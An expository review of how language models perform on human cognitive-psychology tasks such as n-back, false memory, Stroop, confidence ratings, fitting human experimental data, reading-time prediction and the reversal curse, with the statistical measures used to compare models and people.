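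Hu and Lewis's practice sessions make it less plausible that Qwen fell back on the latest letter because it couldn't hold two, as a defender of the capacity account might argue. The researchers showed Qwen short sequences such as t, z, t, h in a single line, so it had almost nothing to remember, and corrected its answers each time. It still compared the second t with the z before it, and in ten attempts it never got two sequences in a row right.

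Language models do not all share a limit of about three. On 10-back, Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 57% of the time, or 72% after worked examples that progressed from 1-back to 10-back. Its match judgments were right 72% of the time without the examples and 85% with them. Two thirds of the letters were non-matches, so a model that always answered "different" would score 67% on these judgments. The named letters are therefore better evidence that Llama was doing the task. Its accuracy declined gradually as *n* increased, so it may have some limit, but one much higher than people's.

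The practice sessions also show that copying the human procedure doesn't always make a test fairer. They were closer to the practice people get than one long worked example is, yet Llama's 3-back score fell from 93% to 62%. In another variant, Hu and Lewis had models recite the latest letters before every answer. Scores improved considerably, even for the weakest models, but people would not have time to do this, so the task was no longer the same.

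### How false alarms lower the n-back score

In CogBattery's version of n-back, which gave models no practice, non-matching letters are either lures or ordinary letters. A lure appeared recently but not at the required distance, such as an immediate repeat in 2-back. Both people and models gave more false alarms to lures than to ordinary letters. But in 2-back, people responded "match" to only 7.1% of ordinary letters, while the models did so for 32.8%.

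In the formula for *d′*, *z* is about −1.47 for people's false alarm rate of .071 and −0.45 for the models' rate of .328. If both had the same hit rate, the false alarms alone would make the models' *d′* about 1.0 lower than people's. With a hit rate of 80%, for example, people would score 2.3 and models 1.3. That difference is as large as the threshold that Gong and colleagues used, and it could arise without the models forgetting any letters.

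Some of the false alarms came from models whose answers barely depended on the letters. A model that answers "match" every time has 100% hits, 100% false alarms and a *d′* of 0. Hou and colleagues found 16 models that gave nearly the same answer throughout, but leaving them out reduced the models' excess false alarm rate over people only from 25.7 to 23.8 percentage points.

Hu and Lewis's explanation doesn't account for this excess either. A model that did 1-back by mistake would respond "match" to immediate repeats, which are lures, but would correctly reject ordinary letters. False alarms to ordinary letters fit better with a general preference for "match", or with a rule such as responding "match" to any letter seen before. An experimenter could test for that rule by comparing false alarms to letters that are new to the sequence with false alarms to letters that last appeared long ago.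 Having the models name the earlier letter, as Hu and Lewis did, would help identify other mistakes.

Only the three models that reasoned before answering separated matches from lures better than people did. Reasoning lets a model write down the recent letters, as in Hu and Lewis's recitation variant, so these models' success may not reflect better memory.

### False memories

The Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task produces false memories with lists of related words. After studying words such as "thread", "pin", "eye" and "sewing", many people say they also saw "needle", which was not on the list. Psychologists suppose that the related words activate the idea of a needle, and that people later mistake this activation for a memory of seeing the word.

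In the human data that Hou and colleagues used, people accepted 77% of the related lures and about 31% of unrelated new words. The 54 models accepted 45% of the lures and about 29% of the unrelated words, so they seem much less prone to this error. A warning about the lures reduced false memories by about 5 percentage points in both groups.

That conclusion changes if we leave out models that could not do the basic task. Only 21 of the 54 models accepted studied words reliably more often than unrelated new ones. Among these 21, the extra false alarms to lures were about 6 percentage points below the human level, and the difference was not statistically reliable. The average for all 54 made the effect look weaker because it included models that could not tell old words from new ones, which would not be expected to accept lures more often than other new words.

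Cao and colleagues got a different result with GPT-4.1, which recognised every studied word and accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of other new words. They interpret this as a human-like false memory effect. But each run had only eight lures, one per list, so GPT-4.1 accepted about one lure per run. The two smaller models in the study rejected every lure. When the list is still in the prompt, a model can check whether "needle" is on it, and a model that does this well should show little or no effect.

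Cao and colleagues found a clearer similarity in the fan effect, in which a fact is harder to recognise if its parts also appear in many other facts. If you learn that the doctor is in the park, the doctor is in the bank and the lawyer is in the park, you may find it hard to say whether the lawyer is in the bank. They gave GPT-4.1 made-up pairs of objects and locations, with each object and location appearing in between 1 and 20 pairs. The model recognised 97% to 99% of the studied pairs however often their items appeared. But the share of new combinations it mistook for studied pairs rose from 17% when each item had appeared once to 53% when each had appeared 20 times.

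In this experiment, GPT-4.1 still remembered the studied pairs but had increasing trouble rejecting new combinations of familiar parts. False alarms also rose from 13% at the start of the test to 65% at the end, as earlier questions lengthened the prompt. Those questions contained the same objects and locations in other combinations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of more competing material.

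### Stroop errors and tests without a clock

In the Stroop task, conflict between the word and the colour lowered the CogBattery models' accuracy from 93% to 56%, but lowered people's accuracy by only 5 points. The models answered with the word instead of the colour on 38% of conflict trials, compared with 4% for people. These answers made up about 84% of the models' errors on those trials.

Models may have poor control over their attention and be unable to ignore the word, or some may have misunderstood which of the two words in the prompt to report. The trials without conflict can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that always reported the word would get them all right. An experimenter could add trials with a neutral word, such as "table" with the colour label "blue". A model that answers "table" has misread the task, while one that answers "blue" but gives the word on conflict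 trials has understood the instruction and shows interference.

The lack of a time limit matters more in the go/no-go task, where participants respond to one colour and hold back for another. People find it hard to hold back because they are responding quickly. They wrongly responded on 21% of the no-go trials and the models on 25%, but the nine largest models made no such errors. Without time pressure, the task only requires following a simple rule, so people and models probably fail for different reasons, even though their average error rates are similar.

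### Confidence and wagers

CogBattery also measures whether people and models know when they are right. In one task, both answered two-option general-knowledge questions in French and rated their confidence. The models were right less often than people (66% vs. 72%) but were more confident (86% vs. 79%).

Hou and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They used a statistic called the type-2 AUROC:

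$$\text{AUROC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here, *C* is the confidence in a randomly chosen right or wrong answer. A score of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about accuracy, and a score of 1 means every right answer got a higher rating than every wrong one. People scored 0.714 and the models 0.573. The models' lower score is a separate weakness from overconfidence, because someone who is too confident about everything can still score well.

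The models' probabilities contained information about accuracy that their confidence ratings left out. Hou and colleagues reran the 51 models that answered directly and recorded the probability each gave to the two options. In the 41 models with enough usable data, these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.763, slightly better than people's ratings, while the same models' stated confidence on the same questions reached only 0.569.

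This resembles the gap that Hu and Frank found between a model's probabilities and its answers to questions about language. Comparing only the probabilities with people's ratings and calling the two equal would be misleading, because people also have to turn a feeling of certainty into a number, and the experimenter can't read that feeling directly. People do better than models on stated confidence, the measure both groups share.

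In the wagering task, participants judged whether strings of letters followed the rules of an invented grammar, then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models made the same bet every time, and 29 of those always bet one sweet. Gemma 3 27B was among the 29, though it classified 87% of the strings correctly. If a right answer wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, a player with that accuracy who can't tell which answers are right should always bet two sweets.

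Most of these constant bets reflected a preference for a label rather than an attitude to risk. In a control experiment, Hou and colleagues labelled the two bets A and B, then swapped the labels. Of the 51 models they reran, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for, and only seven usually changed letters to stay with the same amount. The models also had no sweets to win, so even the bets of a model that consistently chose the same amount would be hard to compare with a person's.

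### Which gaps remain among models that can do the task

Hou and colleagues repeated their comparisons with only the models that passed a basic check on each task, such as scoring above chance on trials without conflict. The table shows how this changed some of the gaps between models and people. A positive gap means the models' figure was higher than people's.

| Measure | People | All 54 models | Gap, all models | Gap, models that passed |
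|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when repeating digits backwards | 4.7 points | 41.9 points | +37.2 | +37.8 (53 models) |
| False alarms to ordinary letters in 2-back | 7.1% | 32.8% | +25.7 | +26.6 (32) |
| Accuracy lost to conflict in Stroop | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | +32.0 | +34.8 (51) |
| Accuracy lost to conflicting arrows | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | +6.5 | +31.9 (18) |
| Extra false alarms to DRM lures | 45.7 points | 16.4 points | −29.3 | −5.8 (21) |
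| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.714 | 0.573 | −0.141 | −0.108 (30) |

The fourth row comes from the flanker task, where participants report which way the middle arrow points and ignore its neighbours. Most models failed the check for this task, and a model that guesses is no less accurate when the neighbours point the other way. Excluding the models that failed revealed a large effect that the average had hidden. In the DRM task, the same exclusion removed most of an apparent difference.

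A model can pass a check and still do the task poorly. Of the 32 models that passed the check on n-back, 19 had an accuracy below 60% when matches and non-matches were weighted equally. Some of the gaps between models and people are smaller in larger models, but larger models are not consistently closer to people.

Psychologists group digit span and n-back under working memory, for example, and Stroop and go/no-go under cognitive control, but these groups may not describe abilities that models have. If they did, a model's score on one task should help predict its scores on others in the same group. Hou and colleagues found that using the groups didn't reliably improve predictions, and about 15% of random groupings of the same sizes predicted scores at least as well. A low n-back score is therefore not enough to conclude that a model has poor working memory in general, though these results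 don't prove that models lack such abilities.

### When old information gets in the way

A model can have the right information in its prompt and still use the wrong part of the prompt. In people, earlier learning can disrupt recall of something newer, as when you keep giving your old phone number. Psychologists call this proactive interference. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested models for it with lists of changing values. In a short example, the value of "visual art" is first Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat and finally seascape, with updates to other categories in between. The model has to give the latest value for each category.

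In the main experiment there were 46 categories, each with between 3 and 400 updates. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a - b \ln(\text{updates per category})$$

Accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. It fell more slowly in larger models, but the maximum prompt length a model could accept made no significant difference. The models' wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same category. When Wang and Sun kept prompt length constant and increased only the number of competing values, accuracy still fell, so length alone does not explain the result.

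Misunderstanding the task is a less likely explanation for the models' errors here than in n-back. All but the smaller models had perfect accuracy when there were few updates, and accuracy still fell with more updates when Wang and Sun first asked the models to describe the goal of the task. Telling the models to ignore the older values helped very little, whereas people benefit from such instructions. *Learning to Forget* (2026), which looks for a remedy based on how sleep consolidates memories, also interprets the result as a working-memory bottleneck separate from prompt length.

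Wang and Sun contrast the models' steady decline with human studies in which interference levels off after a certain point. They suggest that people, unlike models, can detach an outdated value from its category. However, those human studies did not use this test, which contains 18,400 updates at its hardest. Nobody could keep track of 46 categories by listening, but a person with the text on screen could search for the last entry in each. These two conditions would measure different abilities, so the experimenter would have to decide which one is the fair comparison.

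### Making a model forget like a person

Models may do too well on memory tests because the list stays visible to them, so an experimenter can try taking it away. Wang and colleagues first told models to behave like a human participant, and in another version also reminded them that people have limited memory. The instruction alone had no effect on digit span, and the reminder brought only a few models closer to human performance. Giving GPT-5.4 real human answers from the same task made its scores more human-like, but answers from a different memory task did not.

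They then built a system that limited what the model could keep. The model read the material and saved notes in at most four labelled slots, because psychologists estimate that human working memory holds about four chunks of information. It then answered from the notes alone. This brought the scores closer to people's on most tasks, especially digit span.

The models' mistakes were still different. When people got a list of digits wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time. Models that had only been reminded of human limits gave the right number in 87% of their wrong answers, often changing just one or two digits in the middle. Models with four slots tended to cut the list short. Errors also came in runs of different lengths:

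| Participant | Chance of an error right after another error |
|---|---|
| People | 71% |
| Models reminded of human memory limits | 56% |
| Models with four slots | 94% |

A simulation that gets the number of errors right could still be useful, for example to predict which version of a text students will remember best. Wang and colleagues tried this with 100 human readers and invented biographies, each in four versions. Llama 3 8B with four slots made the best predictions. About 65% of the time, it correctly predicted which of two texts people found easier to remember, compared with 50% for guessing.

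## Choosing the model and measuring how closely it fits human data

How human-like a model appears depends partly on which version of it researchers test, how many answers they collect and how they calculate its match with people. The same model can look close to people on one measure and far from them on another, so two published results are comparable only if the researchers made similar choices.

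### Base models, assistants and personas

A researcher who wants to make a claim about ChatGPT has to test ChatGPT, but one who wants a model to stand in for human participants, for example to try out a study cheaply, can choose from many models. Most researchers have chosen assistants because they are easy to use. With a base model, the researcher has to write the experiment as a transcript that stops just before the participant's answer.

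Many researchers also prompt the model to answer as a particular person, or persona, described by details such as age, nationality and education. They hope that different personas will produce the variety found in a group of people.

### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand participants

Collecting more answers from a model gives a more precise estimate of its average answer, but a few runs are often enough. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of runs per question in CogGym from 5 to 50 for one model, Gemma 4 26B, its fit to human averages barely changed (0.49 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1).

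Repeated runs of one model don't make up a population, however many there are, because they lack the differences in knowledge, memory and concerns found among people. The runs share the same weights, and if the prompt is also the same, they differ only in which tokens the software sampled. At temperature 1, GPT-5.2's answers to the same question varied 72% as much as people's, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. A higher temperature would make the answers vary more, but not necessarily where people disagree.

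Wu and colleagues therefore also asked models to estimate how a group of people would answer, for instance what share would pick each option. Gemini's estimates came much closer to the human distribution than its own repeated answers did. But these estimates measure how well a model can predict people's answers, which is different from behaving like people.

Large numbers of runs can also make small effects look important. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2024) ran twelve language experiments on ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller model with public weights, repeating every item 1,000 times. It counted a result as human-like if the model showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as people. By this standard, ChatGPT matched people in ten experiments and Vicuna in seven. The table shows six of the experiments, of which both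 models passed the first four and failed the last two.

| What people do | What the figures compare | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link sounds with shapes | "Round" answers for round-sounding and spiky-sounding invented words | 79% and 49% | 38% and 32% |
| Guess gender from a name's sound | Feminine pronouns after invented names ending in a vowel and in a consonant | 71% and 25% | 40% and 2% |
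| Reuse a recent sentence structure | "Showed his hand to the nurse" structure after using the same one and after using the alternative | 71% and 58% | 81% and 51% |
| Adapt words to the listener | American words for an American and for a British speaker | 93% and 91% | 88% and 65% |
| Shorten predictable words | "Math" rather than "mathematics" in predictive and in neutral sentences | 26% and 20% | 31% and 31% |
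| Use context to settle an ambiguity | Taking "killed the poacher with the rifle" to mean that the poacher had the rifle, when the story has several poachers and when it has one | 6% and 6% | 37% and 36% |

ChatGPT passed the listener test with a difference of two percentage points but failed the word-length test with a difference of six. This can happen because statistical significance depends on how consistent an effect is across items as well as on its size. Passing ten of the twelve tests is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's effects were as large as people's, and many of the experiments had no directly comparable human data.

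The comparison between the two models is also uncertain. Cai and colleagues attribute Vicuna's lower count to its smaller size, but they gave ChatGPT many trials in one conversation and Vicuna a new conversation for each trial.

### Four measures and a worked example

Measures of model-human fit put a number on how close the match is. For individual choices, the usual measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the model gave a high probability to what people actually did:

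$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{person's choice on trial } t)$$

Suppose a person chooses A four times and B once. A model that gives A a probability of 80% every time has an NLL of 0.50, one that gives A 99% has an NLL of 0.93, and one that gives A 50% has an NLL of 0.69. The first two models both predict A and are right four times out of five, but the second scores worse than the 50% model because it gave B a probability of only 1%.

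For ratings, researchers often compare averages. If *h* is the average human answer to an item and *m* the model's average answer, the fit is the squared correlation between them:

$$R^2 = \frac{\left[\sum_i (h_i-\bar{h})(m_i-\bar{m})\right]^2}{\sum_i (h_i-\bar{h})^2 \, \sum_i (m_i-\bar{m})^2}$$

An R² of 1 means that the model's averages, plotted against people's, fall exactly on a straight line. In this invented example, four people and two models rate how much someone is to blame in each of three stories, from 0 to 100.

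| | People's ratings | People's average | Model A, every run | Model B, every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 10, 10, 30, 30 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Story 2 | 20, 20, 80, 80 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Story 3 | 70, 70, 90, 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| R² | | | 1 | 1 |
| Average distance between distributions | | | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Both models have a perfect R², although Model B rates the person in the first story three times as blameworthy as people do. A model that reversed the human ratings would also score 1, because squaring the correlation removes its minus sign. R² also doesn't measure how much people disagreed about the second story, where the average rating was 50 but nobody gave that rating.

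A distance between distributions measures these differences. For ratings, Wu and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, the average distance you would have to move the model's answers along the scale to match people's answers. In the second story, each of Model A's answers has to move 30 points, so the distance is 0.30 of the scale. For multiple-choice questions, they use a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A value of 0 means the two distributions are identical.

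No model can be expected to match human averages perfectly, because another group of people wouldn't either. To estimate how closely two groups would agree, researchers split the participants into random halves and calculate the correlation *r* between the halves' averages. Half a sample gives noisier averages than a whole one, so they adjust the result with the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

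If the halves correlate at 0.90, the full-sample estimate is 0.95, which gives an R² of 0.90. This split-half reliability is a reference level that a model could slightly exceed if it predicted the true population averages, because its predictions would not have the second group's random variation.

### CogGym: 258 experiments and 50 models

Wu and colleagues applied these measures to experiments on everyday reasoning, such as judging blame, inferring what someone wants or predicting how objects will move. Each experiment used text, images or video.

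| R² with human averages | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Best model, all experiments | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Best model, experiments with enough data from individuals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Human split-half reliability | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The reliability figures come from experiments with enough data from individual participants, so the third row is the fairer comparison. For video, that row shows a much larger gap than the headline figure of 0.43 suggests. On text, the models' best estimates of the human distribution were on average 0.10 away from the real one, compared with 0.05 between two groups of people and 0.28 for random answers.

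Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, matched people least closely on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. But topic predicted fit poorly. Gemini's fit ranged from near chance to nearly perfect within a single topic, and sometimes differed widely between experiments from the same paper. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to match people on the same experiments as Gemini, so the variation probably comes from the tasks rather than from one model.

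Wu and colleagues picked out some of the clearest mismatches between models and people. In one task, participants see the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judge whether 41 is likely to come next. Only 18% of the 11 people tested said yes, while Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run because all the numbers are odd. In another, Fred says that his new laptop cost $51. People gave the literal price a probability of only about 19% and also considered prices such as $501 and $1,001, while Gemini gave $51 a probability of 100%. In a third, participants see an object under a cloth and judge what it is. 97% of people correctly chose a bicycle, but the models nearly always chose a table, apparently because they took the outline of the cloth for the outline of the object.

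Low fit could also result from unreliable human data or from mistakes in converting the experiments. To check, Wu and colleagues reran 15 converted experiments with 521 new participants. The new participants' averages had a mean R² of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini's. The gap is therefore real, but smaller than the comparison with split-half reliability suggests, since even the new participants fell short of 0.9. Gemini came closer to the original averages than the new participants did in three of the 15 experiments. In two of the video experiments, its R² was about 0.2 or less, while people's was above 0.8.

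Contamination does not seem to have raised the scores much. Gemini could name the published paper for 29 of 175 experiments, more than any other model. But its fit to the human data was not significantly related to how close it came to the right title. This is only weak evidence, because a model can learn from a paper without being able to name it.

A model might also differ from people because it reasons better than they do. Wu and colleagues could test this only on the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. People were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, and Gemini fit the human data better in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to people's. These results count against the explanation, but 11 experiments are too few to rule it out in general. Most of the other experiments ask for judgments with no correct answer, so reasoning "better than people" has no clear meaning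 in them.

### Psych-201: what post-training and personas do

All but one of the models in CogGym had been post-trained to follow instructions, so its results can't show whether base models would fit human data better. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything one participant saw and did. For each response, the researchers calculated the probability the model gave to the participant's answer, then averaged the negative logs of these probabilities to get the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

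They compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions that had gone through different kinds of post-training. The base model fitted people better in almost every comparison. To express the differences on a common scale, they used Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean NLL after post-training} - \text{mean NLL of base model}}{\text{standard deviation of the NLLs}}$$

| Comparison with the base model | Average *d* |
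|---|---|
| Models trained to follow instructions | 0.11 |
| Reasoning models | 0.14 |
| Models trained to process images | 0.07 |
| Instruction-following models, Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction-following models, Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction-following models, Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction-following models, Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are small by a common convention, which counts even a *d* of 0.2 as small. If the scores were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the base model beat a random score from the post-trained model about 53% of the time. For Qwen3.5 it would be about 55%. The effect recurs across families and sizes, which is strong evidence that post-training lowers fit, but it would be wrong to conclude that base models behave like people and assistants do not.

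The gap widened in newer Qwen generations even though the base models improved. Binz and colleagues conclude that developments in post-training are making models behave less like humans. They showed this trend only for Qwen, so other developers' models may not follow it.

Post-training also makes models more certain of their answers. Too much certainty can raise the NLL without changing a model's most likely answer, as the example with A and B shows. But post-trained models' most likely answers matched people's choices less often than base models' did, so post-training must also have changed some of those answers.

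Binz and colleagues found that assistants fit the human data worse in their usual conversation format than in a transcript. This counts against another objection, that transcripts favor base models because they are trained to continue text, while assistants are trained for conversation. The method may still put reasoning models at a disadvantage, because it scores the next response in the transcript and leaves no room for the model to write out its steps first.

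The gap was largest for experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This would fit with the way intuitive errors disappeared in ChatGPT.

The researchers also used this data to test whether personas affect predictions. Before each transcript, they inserted an imaginary interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. The effect was close to zero, with *d* between −0.02 and 0.02 depending on the model. It was small even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter.

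This is strong evidence against using personas to predict individuals in such experiments. But the transcripts also contained each participant's earlier answers, which may have given the model more information than any description could. Personas might be more useful without those answers. Other researchers have found that personas can bring a model's answers closer to those of a whole group, but that is a different test from predicting individuals.

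### Centaur and its critics

Post-training need not make a model less human-like if the training data consist of human behaviour. Binz and colleagues' Centaur (*Nature*, 2025) is the base version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. In the newer study, they tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data, and it predicted people's responses better than the base model did (average *d* = 0.28, standard error = 0.10). The gain is larger than the losses from ordinary post-training but still modest, and the standard error leaves its true size quite uncertain.

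Centaur did less well in CogGym, where its R² on text was 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary assistant version of the same Llama model. An auxiliary demand may be part of the reason, since CogGym requires answers in a strict data format and Centaur had no training in following instructions. Still, the result suggests that training a model on one large collection of experiments may not make it fit people better on another.

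Critics mainly complain that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people produce their choices. Centaur would probably also fit non-human data that contained regular patterns. A theory of human cognition should rule out some patterns as things people would not do.

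*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar argument about the two-step task, the game with spaceships and planets that tests whether a player plans or acts from habit. Centaur's NLL for human choices in this task was 0.51, about the same as a model that gives each actual choice a probability of 60%. The paper proposes weighing how well a model predicts human choices against how well it respects the limits set by theories of human learning. A model that predicts the choices much better than it respects the limits resembles people only in its output.

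Defenders of Centaur can reply that accurate prediction is useful even without a theory. If a theory predicts people's choices much less accurately than Centaur does, the theory must be missing regularities in the data, which psychologists can then look for. Researchers have already used other neural networks this way to improve theories of decision-making. This reply is a good defence of Centaur as a tool, but it doesn't answer the objection to calling it a theory of the mind.

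Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu raised a different problem in their 2025 paper *Centaur may have learned a shortcut that explains away psychological tasks*. If someone has pressed the left button nine times in a row, for example, a model can predict another left press without using any information about what the buttons do. Success on new tasks doesn't rule this out, because people repeat themselves in new tasks too. A better test is to delete the instructions and outcomes from the transcript and leave only the earlier choices. If the predictions stay just as good, the model was not using the deleted information to make them.

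*MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model predicting the next choice in such transcripts always starts from what a person did before. Even if the model would have gone wrong on the second trial, it predicts the third from the person's actual choices. The paper introduces interactive versions of 25 tasks, in which a model's own choices affect what happens next. In four of the tasks, models made to follow a fixed, human-like sequence of choices would have chosen differently about half the time.

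Centaur's developers partly anticipated this objection by having the model itself play the two-step task. Its simulated players ranged from habitual to planning in roughly the same proportions as people. This is better evidence than predicting the next choice, but it covers only one summary of behaviour in one task.

When models play freely, they may get into situations for which there are no human data. Cao and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on human data for each task and used it to estimate how probable each of a model's choices would be for a person. This reverses the usual NLL, and it can give a model a better (lower) score than a person. Suppose people choose A 80% of the time. A model that always chooses A scores 0.22, while a person who chooses A 80% of the time scores 0.50 on average.

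In the n-back task, GPT-5.6 Luna responded "non-match" on 96% of trials when it had no record of earlier letters, and its accuracy was no better than chance when matches and non-matches counted equally. It still scored higher for human-likeness than people did. When it was given the earlier letters, its accuracy rose to 78% and its human-likeness score fell. In a version of the two-step task, the same model scored above the human reference even though it repeated its first choice 96% of the time, compared with about 50% for simulated people.

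### Whether larger models fit people better

Among CogGym's models with public weights, larger models tended to fit human data more closely. Size correlated with R² at 0.81 for text and at similar levels for images and video. Release date made no consistent difference once Wu and colleagues controlled for size. GPT-4o, an older model, did about as well on text as GPT-5.2 (0.52 and 0.51), though GPT-5.2 was clearly better with images.

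Yet in CogBattery, Hou and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently closer to people. The two studies seem to conflict, but they measured closeness on different kinds of task and in different ways. Hou and colleagues took the difference between a model and the human average, divided by how much people vary:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{|\text{model's result} - \text{human average}|}{\text{standard deviation across people}}$$

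Hou and colleagues found that larger models tended to perform better. But on a task with right answers, better performance brings a model closer to people only until it reaches their level. In the go/no-go task, people wrongly respond on 21% of the trials where they should hold back. A model that improves from 45% errors to 21% gets closer to them, but one that goes on to make no errors moves away again. Most CogGym tasks have no right answers, so a model can't become more accurate than people. On these tasks, a larger model may simply be better at following the story and predicting what people usually think of such cases.

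Very small models, which do badly at almost everything, also account for much of the correlation in CogGym. Llama's R² on text rises from 0.10 with 1 billion parameters to 0.35 with 8 billion and 0.48 with 70 billion, but the much larger Llama 4 Maverick scores only 0.40. Size therefore helps a model do the task at all, but beyond that point its effect depends on the task. A researcher could check this explanation by scoring the same models on both sets of tasks with the same measure.

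### Models that predict words too well

Reading is the clearest case in which improvement first brought models closer to people and then took them further away. People read predictable words faster, so a model that finds words as predictable as readers do should help to explain how long they spend on each one. The usual measure of how unexpected a word is to a model is its surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\ln p(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding words})$$

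Researchers test whether adding surprisal to other information about the words improves predictions of reading times. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, review this work and repeat the analysis with many models. They used two sets of human data, one from readers who pressed a key to reveal each word and one from eye tracking. Models that predicted the text better also explained reading times better, but only up to a point, beyond which better text prediction went with a worse fit to reading times.

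Oh and Linzen blame two kinds of memory for the mismatch with human reading times. The first is what models retain from training. A large model predicts the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", which a human reader may well not expect. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Consistent with this explanation, models predict names much better than readers do, especially when the models are large, and models trained on less text fit reading times better. This evidence is only indirect, however, because less training also changes a model in other ways.

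The second is their access to the text they have just processed. When a passage repeats, a model can predict the second copy almost perfectly, while readers speed up much less than they would if they remembered every word. Models also have less trouble with "The old man the boat", which makes sense only if "man" is a verb. People tend to read "the old man" as a unit and then have to start again, perhaps because they can't keep both readings in mind. When researchers limit a model's access to earlier words, its surprisal usually matches reading times better. This is more direct evidence because only the model's memory has changed.

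These findings are consistent with the steady improvement of base models on Psych-201. That benchmark has the model predict people's answers, so a better predictor fits people better by definition. In reading studies, the model predicts the text, and the writer can know many things the reader doesn't, so a better predictor doesn't necessarily fit the reader better.

Oh and Linzen propose building models with more humanlike memories. One starting point is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, many of them from speech to children or text written for them. Models can learn much of grammar from that amount, but it is not yet clear whether their memory is still superhuman.

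## Testing recall in the reverse direction: the reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can normally answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" A language model may fail to do this. If its training text always puts the name before the description, the model may learn to give the description when asked about the name, but not the reverse. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) used this example and named the failure. The reversal curse concerns facts stored in the model's weights, not facts in the prompt.

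### Designing the test

To test for the reversal curse, an experimenter fine-tunes a model on statements of the form "A is B", then gives it B and asks for A. A wrong answer could have several causes, so the test needs controls. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four conditions, using "Plato taught Aristotle" as an example.

| | Fact in the prompt | Fact only in the weights |
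|---|---|---|
| Forward | "Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach?" | "Who did Plato teach?" |
| Reverse | "Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle?" | "Who taught Aristotle?" |

A model has the reversal curse if it fails only in the bottom right cell, where it must answer the reverse question without the fact in the prompt. Answering the forward question without the fact in the prompt shows that the model learned the fact. Answering the reverse question with the fact in the prompt shows that it understands the question and can turn the statement around. A real test should use invented people, because a model has probably read about Plato and Aristotle in both orders.

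The reverse statement also has to follow from the original. "Eagles are birds" does not imply that birds are eagles, and a woman who is someone's mother may have other children. Each description should therefore fit exactly one person.

Names also differ in how often they appear in the training text, and a model may assign common names a higher probability whatever the question. The experimenter can check for this by comparing the probability of the correct name with that of other names from the same set of facts. If the correct name is no more probable than the others, the model has learned nothing it can use to answer in the reverse direction.

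### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They divided the facts into three groups of 30 and wrote each fact in 30 different ways. One group always put the name first and another always put the description first. The third gave its facts in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on all three groups and tested it on the first two with new wording. These are the results for the largest version:

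| Order in training | Correct when the question had the same order | Correct when the question had the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because reproducing a whole description exactly is harder than reproducing a name, but that difference in difficulty doesn't explain the zeros.

A model that fails to give the right name might still assign it a higher probability than most other names. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities of the correct name and a random name in three training runs for each of four sizes of GPT-3. None of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference. In eleven of them, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one, so the results show no sign of even weak learning in the reverse direction.

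Training on 40,000 documents did not help the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 350 million parameters, recall facts in reverse, and a Llama model failed in the same way. But when the researchers put the fact in the prompt, even this small GPT-3 model gave the reverse answer at least 96% of the time.

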